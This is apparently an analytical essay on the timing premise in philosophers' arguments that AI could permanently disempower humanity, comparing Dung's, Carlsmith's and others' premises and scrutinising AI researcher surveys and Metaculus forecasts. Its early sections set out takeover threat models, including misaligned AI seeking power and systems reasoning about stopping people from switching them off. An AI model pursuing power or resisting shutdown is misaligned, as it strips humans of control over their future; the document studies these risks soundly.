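# When advanced AI will arrive: the timing premise in philosophers' arguments for AI disempowerment

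## The timing premise and the arguments that use it

Several philosophers have argued that artificial intelligence (AI) could permanently disempower humanity. Their arguments usually combine claims about how very capable AI systems would behave with the timing premise, which is the claim that people will be able to build such systems by some date, usually within decades. This premise is an empirical forecast, and philosophers have mostly supported it with evidence from outside philosophy, such as surveys of AI researchers, forecasting websites, trends in computing power, the progress of language models and the stated aims of AI companies.

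Disempowerment is a lasting condition in which humanity can no longer determine its own future. Extinction is one form of it. Leonard Dung, a philosopher who set out the argument premise by premise in *AI and Society* in 2024, explains the other form by comparison with chimpanzees. Chimpanzees still exist, but humans decide how and where they live without regard to what they want. Disempowered humans would be in the same position under AI, which would have to use its power over them, not just have it. Dung thinks extinction is more likely, because an AI with goals of its own could use the resources people live on and would have little reason to keep alive anyone who might interfere.

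### Dung's five premises

In slightly simplified wording, Dung's argument runs:

1. By 2100, humanity is capable of building AI that is capable of permanently disempowering humanity.
2. If humanity is capable of building such AI by 2100, someone will build it by 2100.
3. If someone builds such AI by 2100, someone will build a misaligned version by 2100, meaning one that does not try to do what its designers want.
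4. If someone builds a misaligned version by 2100, at least one such AI will try to disempower humanity permanently.
5. If a misaligned AI with this capability makes the attempt, it will have permanently disempowered humanity by 2100.

The conclusion is that by 2100 AI will have permanently disempowered humanity. Only premise 1 is unconditional. Premises 2 to 5 are conditionals, each starting from the claim that the previous premise ends with. Someone who rejects premise 1 can therefore accept the other four without having to accept the conclusion.

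Dung suggests reading the argument in terms of probability. Since it is logically valid, the conclusion is at least as probable as the five premises taken together:

P(conclusion) ≥ P(1 and 2 and 3 and 4 and 5)

The right-hand side can never exceed the probability of premise 1. If a reader gives premise 1 a probability of 20%, the argument sets a lower bound of at most 20% on the probability of disempowerment by 2100, reaching 20% only if the reader is certain of everything else. The true probability could be higher, because disempowerment might come about in ways the argument leaves out. Dung's example is people deliberately releasing an AI that aims to overpower humanity.

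### What premise 1 claims

Dung uses "capable" in a strong sense. Magnus Carlsen, the chess champion, is capable of beating Dung at chess because he would win if he tried, even though he might lose on purpose. Similarly, AI is capable of disempowering humanity if an attempt to do so would succeed. In a weaker sense, a non-negligible chance of success would be enough. Dung doesn't use the weaker sense because he wants to argue that disempowerment will happen, not merely that it might.

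This choice makes premise 5 nearly a tautology, because an AI that would succeed if it tried, and does try, will succeed. The premise could fail only on timing, since an AI that appeared in the late 2090s might not prevail until after 2100. Dung answers that the grounds for premise 1 point to an earlier arrival and a quick result. Premise 1 therefore includes the claim that AI could overcome human resistance, which makes it a much larger claim than a forecast of how AI systems will perform on tests.

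"Humanity is capable of building" is also conditional. Dung means that if states, companies and other key actors put enough effort into building such AI, and little enough into stopping it, they will build it. Premise 1 is therefore a claim about feasibility, namely that by 2100 humanity will, if it tries, build AI that will, if it tries, disempower humanity. Premise 2 is that people will actually make the effort. Dung supports it by pointing to commercial and military incentives and to the tendency of algorithms and cheap hardware to spread, until many actors can build advanced AI and some of them are reckless. Premises 3 and 4 together add that the AI will try to disempower humanity.

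A worldwide ban that held until 2100 would falsify premise 2 but not premise 1. Dung concedes that a nuclear war that ended technological progress would count against premise 1. He tells readers to lower their confidence according to how likely they think such a collapse is, or to read the whole argument as assuming that it doesn't happen.

The division matters for anyone who borrows a forecast. A prediction of when some kind of AI *will exist* already covers both whether people can build it and whether they will. Since nobody can build what is not feasible, the probability that such AI is feasible by 2100 is at least as high as the probability that it exists by then. But a reader who uses the forecast probability of existence for premise 1, and then lowers the probability of premise 2 to allow for a ban, counts the ban twice.

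Dung acknowledges that the year 2100 is a compromise. A later date would make the premise easier to believe, but an earlier one would make the conclusion more alarming. With the date set at 2100, the conclusion implies that most children born today will live to see AI disempower humanity.

Premise 1 also concerns which kinds of AI could overpower humanity, and no forecast of when AI will arrive can settle that. Dung thinks many kinds of what he calls powerful AI (PAI) could. PAI surpasses humans in some domains that confer significant power, such as scientific research, military strategy or hacking. He argues that AI processes signals far faster than neurons do, does not tire, and can coordinate almost instantly. The computing power used to train one such system could also run hundreds of thousands of copies. People might voluntarily connect these systems to the internet and to critical infrastructure,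 and the systems might help design better successors.

Dung argues that artificial general intelligence (AGI), which he defines as AI superior to humans in all or virtually all cognitive capacities, could arrive by 2100. He argues that language models have improved steadily as developers made them larger, and that nobody has identified an important capacity that fails to improve in this way. He also cites a projection by the researcher Ajeya Cotra that the computing power available for training the largest models will grow by roughly ten orders of magnitude, a factor of ten billion, between 2025 and 2100. He adds that the time left until 2100 is longer than the history of AI research since 1956. He calls this reasoning tentative and claims only "a significant probability" of AGI by then, without giving a number.

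### Other versions of the premise

Carlsmith (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, had already given an argument of similar shape, in six premises and with 2070 as its date. Joseph Carlsmith wrote it at Open Philanthropy, a grant-making foundation. In his first premise he claims that by 2070 it will become possible and financially feasible to build APS systems. The letters stand for three properties:

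- **Advanced capability.** The system outperforms the best humans at some set of tasks that give great power in today's world to whoever does them very well. Carlsmith lists research, engineering, strategy, hacking and persuasion.
- **Agentic planning.** The system makes plans and carries them out, in pursuit of objectives, on the basis of a model of the world. AlphaGo, a program that plays the board game Go, qualifies. A thermostat does not, and neither does a language model that writes out a business plan on request, unless it produces the plan in order to promote objectives of its own.
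- **Strategic awareness.** The model of the world is good enough to represent what would follow from gaining or keeping power over people. A system with this property could work out, about as well as a person, what would happen if it had more computing power or if it tried to stop people from switching it off. AlphaGo fails here, because its model covers only the board.

Carlsmith's credence in this premise was about 65%. He could imagine going somewhat lower, but he thought anything under about 10% was "weirdly confident". The figure drew on investigations by Open Philanthropy, and he listed three quick data points: a model by Cotra that puts more than 65% on transformative AI by 2070, two questions on the public forecasting website Metaculus, and a 2017 survey of AI experts, whose answers he thought were too inconsistent to give the exact numbers much weight. None of the three is about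 APS systems. Dung describes this as second-order evidence, meaning evidence about what other people have concluded, and tries to give direct reasons instead. The two cases still overlap, because Dung takes his projection of computing power from the same work by Cotra.

Carlsmith's 65% would not be a sound estimate for Dung's premise 1 even if the dates matched, because Dung's threshold is higher. Carlsmith deliberately set a low threshold. He wanted a condition that dangerous AI would have to meet, and he accepted that some APS systems might threaten nobody. He had not heard of a threshold both necessary and sufficient for danger, and doubted that one exists. He leaves to his fifth premise the question of whether these systems' pursuit of power would grow into the disempowerment of everyone, while Dung's word "capable" already includes it. Carlsmith chose 2070 so that he and many of his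 readers could expect to live to see whether the claims came true, and he noted that the main arguments do not require any particular period.

Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne, in *AI Survival Stories*, work with two premises: AI systems will become extremely powerful, and if they do, they will destroy humanity. "Extremely powerful" means capable of threatening human survival, and they count extinction, near-extinction and the loss of human autonomy as failures to survive. Their time frame is a few thousand years. The first premise fails if the science proves too difficult (a "technical plateau") or if humanity bans the research (a "cultural plateau"). Their first premise therefore combines what Dung divides between premises 1 and 2.

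They illustrate the argument with sample probabilities for imaginary characters, whose estimates of a technical plateau run from 0.05 to 0.9. A character's credence in the first premise is the chance of no technical plateau multiplied by the chance of no cultural plateau given no technical one. This is 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81 for the "pessimist", 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25 for the "moderate optimist", and 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01 for the "strong optimist". They call the strong optimist's outlook inappropriate, but none of these credences are their own.

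A horizon of millennia also changes which objections matter. Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne argue against a technical plateau by pointing to the new abilities that appear in larger models and to scaling laws, which are fitted formulas relating a model's errors to its size, data and computing power. They mention two replies, that scaling will not produce planning and that developers will run short of human-written data, but say both may bear more on the next few decades than on the next few thousand years. That seems right, and it makes their premise much easier to defend than Carlsmith's, since a fifty-year delay could falsify a claim about 2070 but would hardly affect theirs.

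Older texts argued that superintelligence was coming and treated disaster as one possible result. In *The Singularity*, Chalmers (2010) claimed that AI of at least average human intelligence would arrive "before long", AI more intelligent than any human soon after that, and superintelligence soon after that. "Before long" meant within centuries and "soon after" within decades. Each claim held only "absent defeaters", by which he meant disasters, lack of interest and active prevention. His premises therefore make exceptions for both a ban and a war, whereas Dung counts a ban against one premise and a war against another.

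Chalmers thought his dates were conservative, and they were compared with those of his predecessors. I. J. Good had predicted an ultraintelligent machine by 2000, Vernor Vinge greater-than-human intelligence between 2005 and 2030, Eliezer Yudkowsky a singularity (a runaway growth of machine intelligence) by 2021, and Ray Kurzweil human-level AI by 2030. Chalmers's own credence in human-level AI before 2100 was "somewhere over one-half", but he would have been surprised to see it within three decades, or before about 2040. He distrusted extrapolation from hardware because he thought the bottleneck was finding the right algorithms. One of his arguments for the first premise is that the brain is a machine, that people will be able to emulate it closely, and that an emulated brain would be AI. This argues that AI is possible, and only the general progress of science in understanding and simulating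 biological machines bears on when it will arrive.

Nick Bostrom became less definite about dates over time. *How Long Before Superintelligence?* (1998) argues for superhuman AI within the first third of the twenty-first century, based on estimates of the brain's processing power and of when hardware would match it. His book *Superintelligence* (2014) is more guarded. It sums up expert opinion as allowing human-level machine intelligence "a fairly sizeable chance of being developed by mid-century", with some chance of a much earlier or much later date (quoted in Brundage 2015, *Taking superintelligence seriously*). In *Five ways the superintelligence revolution might happen*, published in The Conversation also in 2014, he said he had no strong opinion about the timing. He cited a survey of leading researchers, where in 1998 he had used his own comparison of brains and computers. The survey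 gave a 50% probability by 2050, which he said did not seem "entirely crazy".

### Capability thresholds

These authors set different thresholds, so a date means little unless the reader knows which threshold it refers to. The lowest is PAI, which requires only superiority in some domains that confer power. An APS system must meet much the same condition and also plan and be strategically aware, so an excellent hacking program with no objectives of its own could be PAI but not an APS system.

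AGI is a more demanding standard. Dung requires that it surpass humans in virtually all cognitive capacities, while other writers require only human-level ability or use the term to mean an ability to learn as humans do. Carlsmith observes that people sometimes use it to mean nothing more definite than "the big AI thing".

In surveys, high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) is the point at which unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. HLMI adds cost and physical work to the requirements for AGI, so an AGI that could outthink everyone but could not repair a roof would not qualify. HLMI is only roughly a higher standard than AGI, however, because it describes a level of automation that many specialised machines might reach together without any of them being an AGI. The survey that Bostrom cited in 2014 used a similar term for a lower standard, which a machine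 meets if it does the work of most professions no worse than an ordinary person would.

The highest level is superintelligence, which Bostrom defines as an intellect that greatly exceeds human performance in virtually all domains of interest. Chalmers requires a system at least as far beyond the most intelligent human as that human is beyond a mouse. Dung makes the comparison with dogs.

Transformative AI does not belong on this scale because it is defined by its effect, a change comparable to the agricultural or industrial revolution. That effect depends on how widely a technology is used as well as on how capable it is, so a fairly limited technology might be transformative if everybody used it. AI that disempowered all humans would count as transformative, but as Carlsmith points out, a transformation of that kind is what the argument is meant to predict, "the result, not the cause".

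A forecast for a higher threshold can support a claim about a lower one when any system that meets the higher must also meet the lower. Every AGI in Dung's sense is also a PAI, so PAI is at least as likely as AGI by any given year, and Dung can use evidence about AGI to support a claim about PAI. The inference doesn't work in the other direction, so a 50% chance of HLMI by some year gives no figure for superintelligence. Transformative AI and APS systems don't entail each other, and Carlsmith needs some further reason to treat a forecast of one as evidence about the other. The wording of a threshold can also matter a great deal. In the 2017 survey that Carlsmith cites, the median probability that machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply by 2066 was above 30% or above 50%, depending on how the surveyors asked, while the median for "full automation of labor" by the same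 year was 3% or 10%.

The wider literature on AI risk also mixes thresholds. In *Artificial Intelligence*, a review of arguments for catastrophic risk in *Philosophy Compass* (2024), Bales, D'Alessandro and Kirk-Giannini write that we may soon share the world with highly capable thinking machines. In a footnote on how soon, they cite a 2023 survey of AI researchers, which gave even odds of superhuman general-purpose AI by 2047, and Metaculus, which in January 2024 gave 2032 for human-level AI. They also cite a comparison and synthesis of published timelines by Wynroe and colleagues (2023). The fifteen-year gap may partly reflect a difference between forecasters and researchers, and partly the difference between human-level and superhuman AI. They do not separate the two, although they warn that past predictions about AI suggest the field is especially hard to foresee. In a neighbouring footnote,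 they quote DeepMind and OpenAI on their aim of building AGI.

| Text | Threshold | Date | Credence | Evidence cited |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bostrom, *How Long Before Superintelligence?* | Superintelligence | First third of the 21st century | No figure in the abstract | Processing power of the brain, hardware trends, routes to the software |
| Chalmers | AI at average human level, then superintelligence | Within centuries; before 2100 for his own credence | Over one-half for human-level AI before 2100 | Possibility of brain emulation, general progress of science |
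| Bostrom, *Superintelligence*, as quoted by Brundage | Human-level machine intelligence | Mid-century | "Fairly sizeable chance" | Expert opinion |
| Bostrom in The Conversation | Human-level machine intelligence (most professions) | 2050 | 50%, the survey's figure | Survey of leading AI researchers |
| Carlsmith | APS systems | 2070 | About 65% | Cotra's model and other Open Philanthropy investigations, Metaculus, 2017 expert survey |
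| Dung | AI capable of disempowering humanity (many kinds of PAI) | 2100 | "A significant probability" | Scaling laws, progress of language models, Cotra's projection of computing power |
| Bales and colleagues | Human-level or superhuman general AI | "Soon" | None of their own | 2023 researcher survey, Metaculus, synthesis by Wynroe and colleagues, company aims |
| Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne | "Extremely powerful" AI | A few thousand years | Illustrative values only | Scaling laws, new abilities in larger models, talent and money in the field |

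## Surveys of AI researchers

Philosophers who support the timing premise with expert opinion have mostly drawn on two projects. In 2014, Bostrom cited a survey he had carried out with the philosopher Vincent Müller. Carlsmith, and later Bales and colleagues, cited a series of surveys led by Katja Grace at AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley, California.

### Samples, questions and dates

Müller and Bostrom's *Future progress in artificial intelligence* (2016; online preprint 2025) reports the results of a short questionnaire sent to four groups of experts in 2012 and 2013. Müller and Bostrom asked when machines would be able to carry out most human professions. The combined median answers, as Bostrom gives them in *Superintelligence*, were a 10% chance by 2022, 50% by 2040 and 90% by 2075. In The Conversation, he quoted a 50% chance by 2050, which matches the median for some of the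 groups but not for all respondents together. Müller and Bostrom chose the groups, so the results depend on their choice of experts.

AI Impacts instead contacts everyone who has recently published at certain leading venues, or a random share of them, and has done this four times. In 2016 and 2022 the venues were NeurIPS and ICML, two large machine-learning conferences, and the questions were almost identical, according to AI Impacts' *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2022). Carlsmith calls the 2016 round a 2017 survey, after its year of publication. In 2022, 738 people answered.

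Writers on AI risk quote the third round most. In *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024) report that they widened the pool to six venues, reached 18,459 working e-mail addresses in October 2023, and received 2,778 responses (15%). The 2022 invitation had gone to less than a third as many people, so that year's response rate was above 11%.

Grace and colleagues asked respondents when HLMI would be feasible, not when it would be adopted. They told respondents to assume that science continues without major disruption, and to ignore tasks where being human is an advantage in itself, such as serving on a jury. Under these conditions, the combined forecast was a 10% chance of HLMI by 2027 and a 50% chance by 2047.

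AI Impacts ran the fourth round in December 2024 but published it only in September 2026. *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), an article on the Hungarian business news site Portfolio, gives the main figures. The surveyors wrote to 19,874 addresses and 2,052 people replied, about 10%. After removing people they had invited by mistake, they analysed 1,580 responses. The even-odds date for HLMI had moved to 2042.

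In every round, some respondents answered a different question, about the "full automation of labor" (FAOL). This is the point when machines could do every *occupation* better and more cheaply than human workers.

| Fieldwork | Venues | 50% chance of HLMI | 50% chance of FAOL | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | NeurIPS, ICML | 2061 | After 2121 | More than 60 years |
| 2022 | NeurIPS, ICML | 2060 | 2164 | 104 years |
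| 2023 | Six venues | 2047 | 2116 | 69 years |
| 2024 | Six venues | 2042 | 2098 | 56 years |

AI Impacts first reported the 2022 date for HLMI as 2059, and small changes in data cleaning later moved it by a year.

### How the answers become one date

Each respondent entered numbers that completed three pairs of a year and a probability, without drawing or seeing a curve. In the half of the 2023 sample that supplied years, the median answers for HLMI were 5 years for a 10% chance, 20 years for 50% and 50 years for 90%.

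Grace and colleagues turned each person's three points into a continuous curve F(t), the probability that HLMI will be feasible within t years. They used the cumulative gamma distribution:

F(t) = (1/Γ(k)) ∫₀^(t/θ) x^(k−1) e^(−x) dx

The parameter k sets the shape of the curve and θ stretches it along the time axis, while Γ(k) is a constant that makes the curve level off at 1. For each respondent a program finds the k and θ that minimise the sum of the squared differences between the curve and the three stated probabilities. The surveyors then average the curves of all N respondents, year by year:

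A(t) = (F₁(t) + F₂(t) + … + F_N(t)) / N

A(t), the respondents' average probability, reaches 50% in 2047. People often call 2047 the median forecast, which wrongly suggests that half the respondents named an earlier year and half a later one.

In *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, Adamczewski (2024) reanalysed the 2023 data to see how much these steps matter. A gamma curve has only two parameters, so it can pass through any two of a respondent's points but usually not all three. Many individual fits are poor. For example, one respondent gave a 90% chance within 150 years, but the fitted curve put the chance at 99.98%. When Adamczewski replaced the gamma curves with more flexible ones that match all three points exactly, the combined forecast hardly changed.

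The averaging matters more. If half of a group is certain that something will happen by 2060 and the other half is certain it never will, the group's average probability is 50% from 2060 onwards, although nobody in it thinks the odds are even. The answers on FAOL come close to this. For 2080 and 2100, Adamczewski found one large cluster of respondents with probabilities near zero and another with probabilities near one. The answers on HLMI are also skewed, but he found no such split.

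Averaging the years instead of the probabilities doesn't work, because some respondents wrote "never" or "infinity", which the surveyors recorded as 100 million years. A few such answers raise the mean for a 50% chance of FAOL to about 784,000 years, while the median is 70.

Another option is to take the geometric mean of the odds, which gives more weight to extreme opinions. If one forecaster says 10% and another says 1%, the arithmetic mean is 5.5%, and the geometric mean of the odds corresponds to a probability of 3.2%. If the second forecaster says 0.1% instead, the arithmetic mean falls only to 5.05%, while the geometric result falls to 1.0%. But this method doesn't work when anyone answers exactly 0% or 100%, as many respondents did. Adamczewski chose to use the median probability in each year, though he said he had very low confidence that this was better than the mean.

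### Framing effects

Grace and colleagues asked every timing question in two formats. They randomly assigned half the respondents to give years for fixed probabilities and the other half to give probabilities for fixed years. With random assignment and samples of this size, the two groups should give nearly the same forecast.

The two question formats produced different answers. Among people who supplied years, the median answer was that HLMI has a 50% chance within 20 years. Among people who supplied probabilities, the median chance within 20 years was 30%, and it reached 50% only at 40 years. After fitting and averaging, the 50% date is 17 years away in one format and 34 in the other. AI Impacts found the same pattern in earlier rounds, and Grace and colleagues say they do not know which format is more accurate. They weight the two equally, so their 2047 estimate falls between the two dates.

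The gap between HLMI and FAOL is wider and harder to justify. An occupation is a bundle of tasks, or perhaps one complex task. If machines can do every task better and more cheaply than people, they can presumably do every occupation too, so FAOL should be at least as probable as HLMI by any given year. Yet the combined forecasts put FAOL later than HLMI, by 69 years in the 2023 survey. Respondents were again assigned to the questions at random, so it is very unlikely that the gap arose because those asked about occupations were more sceptical to begin with.

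Grace and colleagues call the result surprising and list some possible causes. Only the HLMI question included the assumption that science continues undisrupted, so people who expected a war or a collapse had a reason to give later dates for FAOL. The FAOL question came after questions about truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers, and after a request to name an occupation that would be among the last to be automated. Thinking through particular jobs may have made people more cautious. Some may also have thought of physical work when they read "occupation" but not when they read "task". Some may have estimated when employers would adopt the machines, despite the instruction not to.

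If fear of disruption explains the gap, the HLMI figure suits Dung's first premise better, because readers may take that premise to assume that no collapse occurs. If the concrete examples explain it, the FAOL figure may come from more careful thought and deserve more trust. Grace and colleagues did not test these explanations against each other, so it remains unclear which date to use.

Adamczewski's own solution is to treat the questions as two wordings of the same question and pool the answers with equal weight. The table gives the years in which each version of the 2023 forecast reaches 20%, 50% and 80%. His recalculation gives FAOL a 50% chance by 2110, compared with the published 2116.

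| Version of the 2023 forecast | 20% | 50% | 80% |
|---|---|---|---|
| HLMI, mean of probabilities | 2031 | 2047 | 2110 |
| FAOL, mean of probabilities | 2051 | 2110 | 2843 |
| Both questions pooled, median | 2048 | 2073 | 2103 |

Pooling gives a single headline result but hides the disagreement between the two groups. Adamczewski acknowledges that a purist could say expert opinion on the matter is "undefined or unstable".

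### How philosophers have used the figures

Carlsmith reported the disagreement and gave the exact numbers little weight. His figures for HLMI by 2066 (above 30% or above 50%) are higher than those for full automation (3% or 10%) because HLMI was defined in terms of tasks and full automation in terms of occupations. The difference within each pair seems to come from the two answer formats. His caution was reasonable, and the same effects appeared again about two years later in a much larger sample.

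Bales and colleagues quoted the date for HLMI, 2047, and left out the date for FAOL, 2116. This is the usual practice. Adamczewski looked at the first twenty articles that Google Scholar listed as citing the 2023 survey, and seven of them gave a date for HLMI or FAOL. Six of the seven, including the one by Bales and colleagues, gave only the HLMI date, and the seventh gave both. The omission matters because they cite 2047 to support the word "soon", which a reader who saw only 2116 would hardly accept.

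The choice between HLMI and FAOL matters less for premises with later dates. By 2100, the end of Dung's period, the HLMI forecast is between 50% and 80%, and the FAOL forecast is a little under 50%. Both are compatible with the "significant probability" that Dung claims. By 2070, Carlsmith's date, the HLMI forecast is again between 50% and 80%, while the FAOL forecast is between 20% and 50%. Carlsmith's own estimate of 65% is within the HLMI range but well above the FAOL range.

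The surveys also suit Dung's first premise because they ask when something will be feasible, not whether anyone will decide to build it. A reader can therefore use them for that premise without counting the possibility of a ban twice. Since HLMI, like AGI, would include PAI, the probability of HLMI by a given year is a minimum for the probability of PAI by then, provided one trusts the figure.

Dung's premise also requires that such machines could defeat humanity, but they might not be able to, and none of the timing questions covered this. The closest question was about how AI would develop after HLMI. In 2023 the median respondent gave a 10% chance that AI would be vastly better than humans at all professions within two years of HLMI, and a 60% chance within thirty years. If disempowerment would take superintelligence, it would therefore probably come later than HLMI, perhaps by decades.

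### Who answers

Only 15% of the researchers invited responded, so the opinions of the other 85% are unknown. Grace defended the method in AI Impacts' 2025 *FAQ*, citing an analysis of 199 surveys in which the median response rate was 26% but rates of around 10% were normal for invitation lists as long as hers. A similarly sized survey of AI researchers, published in 2025, had a response rate of 4%.

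A low response rate biases the results only if the people who answer think differently from those who don't. AI Impacts tried to prevent this by describing the topic vaguely, as the future of AI progress, and by offering each respondent $50, after a pilot in which people offered money replied much more often. About 95% of those who answered any question finished the survey, so few can have quit because the questions annoyed them.

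Much of Grace's defence addresses a different worry, that people alarmed about AI might have inflated the answers about extinction. She points out that respondents who had thought little or very little about the social effects of smarter-than-human machines gave a median probability of 5% for extinction or similarly severe disempowerment, the same as everyone else. This is good evidence that alarmed respondents did not produce that result. It is weaker evidence that the forecast dates are unbiased, because enthusiasm for the technology could bias a forecast of its arrival without making anyone worry about extinction.

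*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a 2026 review of forecasting methods, notes that surveys may over-represent researchers who are optimistic about the potential of their field. People who doubt that AI will advance far have less reason to make a career of it, and a higher response rate would not bring them into the sample.

Other distortions may make the forecast date too late. People who took their first degree in Asia expected HLMI eleven years earlier than the rest, but were only 84% as likely as the average invitee to respond. Correcting for their lower response rate would make the date earlier. The 2024 survey also probably has too few people from the leading AI companies because, as Portfolio reports from the study, those companies publish less and less at the venues from which the surveyors take names. This would make the date too late if company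 researchers expect HLMI sooner than academics do, but we can't tell from the sample whether they do.

The wording of the question is enough to move the forecast between 2047 and 2116. None of the biases that AI Impacts has been able to measure looks large enough to do that. Even if every researcher had replied, the survey would still have produced two incompatible dates, which is a bigger problem than non-response for anyone who wants to use one of them.

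### Expertise and moving dates

AI researchers know how their systems work and have watched them improve, but forecasting the technology of the 2040s is a different skill. It also depends partly on matters outside their training, such as investment, regulation and chip supply. Grace and colleagues acknowledge this, citing earlier research in which subject-matter experts forecast poorly. They also treat the framing effects in their own survey as evidence against the accuracy of its results. If a small change of wording moves a forecast by decades, most respondents probably had no settled estimate before the survey.

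In reply, they argue that an average of many noisy guesses can be fairly accurate even when most of them are bad. That is true when the errors are independent and cancel out. But averaging does not remove an error that respondents share, such as one caused by the wording of a question or the mood of a particular year, and a larger sample only makes the biased average more precise.

How far the dates move between rounds gives some idea of how firm the opinions are. From 2016 to 2022, the even-odds date for HLMI moved by one year. Over the next 14 months or so, it came forward 13 years, and the date for FAOL came forward 48. By December 2024, the HLMI date had come forward another five years. The wider range of publication venues in the 2023 survey doesn't explain that year's large shift, since respondents who had published at NeurIPS or ICML gave much the same answers as the whole sample.

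ChatGPT and GPT-4 appeared between the 2022 and 2023 rounds, and researchers may have reasonably revised their forecasts after seeing machines do things they had expected to take another decade. But forecasts for nearer and more definite targets changed much less. Grace and colleagues asked in both years about the same 32 specific tasks, such as folding laundry or writing a hit song. The expected date moved one year earlier on average, and for eleven of the tasks it moved later. If the new systems had given researchers precise information about the pace of progress, one would expect the task forecasts to have changed more too. The large shift in long-range forecasts looks more like a change in researchers' general sense of what is possible.

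Three revisions, one of them very small, are weak evidence that the forecast date will keep getting earlier or that the true date is before 2042, though the series is sometimes read that way. A well-calibrated forecaster also can't predict which way her probabilities will move. If researchers could tell today that next year they would raise their probability of HLMI by 2040, they should raise it now. A run of revisions in the same direction suggests that researchers were slow to take in the evidence before 2022, but it doesn't show whether they are still too slow or have now gone too far.

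### Why researchers disagree

Respondents also disagree more than the averages show. In Adamczewski's pooled version of the 2023 data, the middle half of the estimates for 2048 runs from 1% to 60%. Some of this spread arises because different people answered differently worded questions, but most of it would remain within any single question. Respondents seem unaware of how much they disagree. When the surveyors asked how much they disagreed with the typical AI researcher about the timing of HLMI, 44% said "not much" and only 10% said "a lot".

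One source of disagreement is whether present methods are enough. *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI*, an article on the Romanian technology site Playtech, reports an October 2026 poll of 103 researchers by the online publication Cybernews. The poll defined AGI as a system that performs a wide range of intellectual tasks at least as well as a well-trained person, including tasks outside its training. On that definition, 22.3% said AGI already exists, a further 24.3% expected it within two years and another 19.4% within three to five. Yet 52.4% said reaching it would take a fundamental breakthrough. These shares add up to more than 100%, so if the same people answered both questions, at least 18% think both that AGI is here or at most five years away and that it needs a breakthrough. Some of them may expect the breakthrough soon, and others may not have compared their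 two answers.

The poll is small, and participants needed only to have contributed to AI papers, including unreviewed ones. Its figures also can't be compared with the AI Impacts dates, because AGI in this sense doesn't have to do physical work or cost less than human workers. But more than a fifth of the participants said that AGI had already arrived, which shows how much researchers can disagree about the threshold alone.

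Researchers also differ over what they would accept as a sign of progress. In interviews for *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026), a researcher at a leading AI company reported planning around the length of task that models can complete, assuming that it doubles every four months. On that assumption, forty-hour tasks were perhaps five doublings, or 20 months, away. Another passage in the interviews instead sets the milestone at an AI that proposes a new idea for training models and verifies that it works at large scale. A researcher can extrapolate task lengths to predict a date, but someone waiting for an original idea has no trend to extrapolate and may see little or no progress in the same year's results.

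Experts are also split on questions narrower than AGI. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* reports that in a 2025 survey by the Forecasting Research Institute, a quarter of the experts gave AI an 81% chance of solving one of the Millennium Prize Problems in mathematics by 2040, and another quarter gave it 30%. Success on these problems is about as clearly defined as it could be, so vagueness about words like "intelligence" cannot fully explain the disagreement.

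### What defenders can still claim

AI Impacts asks readers to treat the forecasts as rough estimates. Grace argues that they are worth collecting because people used to say that nobody who works in AI worries about existential risk, and the answers show this to be false. The surveys also show that people inside the field, not only outsiders and enthusiasts, take human-level AI this century seriously. Thousands of published researchers gave it even odds by the 2040s under one wording and a substantial chance by 2100 under the other, so long timelines are not the consensus of the field.

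The survey result least favourable to the timing premise comes from the 2023 respondents who were asked how likely the full automation of occupations was by fixed years. Their median probability for 2073, fifty years away, was 10%. Carlsmith called a credence below about 10% "weirdly confident" for APS systems by 2070. An APS system is a much easier target than the automation of every job, so a researcher could consistently give it a far higher probability. The surveyors never asked about APS systems or anything close to them, and showing that readers with low credences disagree with the experts would require a survey that did.

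## Forecasting platforms and the record of past predictions

Forecasting platforms score people on their accuracy and let them revise their forecasts at any time, whereas researchers who fill in a survey usually answer once and never learn how accurate they were. Carlsmith and Bales et al. both cite Metaculus, a platform where anyone can register and make forecasts.

### How Metaculus scores and combines forecasts

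Metaculus' *Scores FAQ* explains its scoring with the example of a die. Suppose a site gave forecasters a score equal to the probability they had assigned to whatever happened. Someone who thinks a fair die has a 17% chance of landing on six would average 0.72 by saying so, but 0.80 by claiming 5%. Metaculus therefore uses the natural logarithm:

score = ln p

Here p is the probability the forecaster gave to the actual outcome. Under this rule, the honest 17% scores −0.45 on average and the dishonest 5% scores −0.54, so forecasters do best by reporting what they believe. For a question about a date, forecasters spread their probability over a range of dates, and p is the height of their probability curve on the date the event happens.

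Metaculus rescales these scores so that 0 means no better than chance and 100 means a perfect forecast on a yes-or-no question. The median score on yes-or-no questions resolved by November 2023 was 17. The figure others quote is the "community prediction", a time-weighted median of everyone's forecasts. Metaculus says it is more accurate than most of the individual forecasts in it.

The scoring gives people much less reason to be careful about AGI. Metaculus averages each person's score over the whole period until the question's scheduled closing date, and counts the time after an early resolution as zero. Its two main AGI questions opened in 2020 and close around 2200. Someone who expects AGI in 2120 will not live to see that forecast scored. If AGI arrived in January 2030, only about ten of the 180 years would add to the score, so an excellent forecast would get about an eighteenth of its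 usual score.

### What the two AGI questions require

Carlsmith reported in April 2021 that the median Metaculus forecast for when the first AGI would be publicly known was 2038. His wording matches the Metaculus question *When will the first Artificial General Intelligence system be devised, tested*. A user named Anthony (2020) wrote that question, and the site later gave it a more modest title, *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised, tested* (2020). Carlsmith also cited a 54% chance of "human-machine intelligence parity" by 2040, from a separate question.

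Bales and colleagues took their date of 2032 from the Metaculus question *When will the first general AI system be devised, tested* (2020), which sets a higher standard. Manifold, a play-money prediction market, copied the criteria in full. Both questions require a single unified system that can, for example, explain its own reasoning on the test problems.

| Ability | Weakly general AI | First general AI |
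|---|---|---|
| Conversation | Pass a Turing test of the kind that would win the Loebner Silver Prize | Pass a two-hour Turing test with text, images and audio, in which the judges try to expose the machine |
| Language or knowledge | Score 90% on a test of common-sense reading (the Winograd Schema Challenge) | Average 90% on a large set of questions from many fields |
| Mathematics or programming | Reach the 75th percentile on the SAT mathematics section, working from images of the pages, with fewer than ten SAT exams in its training data | Solve 90% of a set of interview-level programming problems with its first answer |
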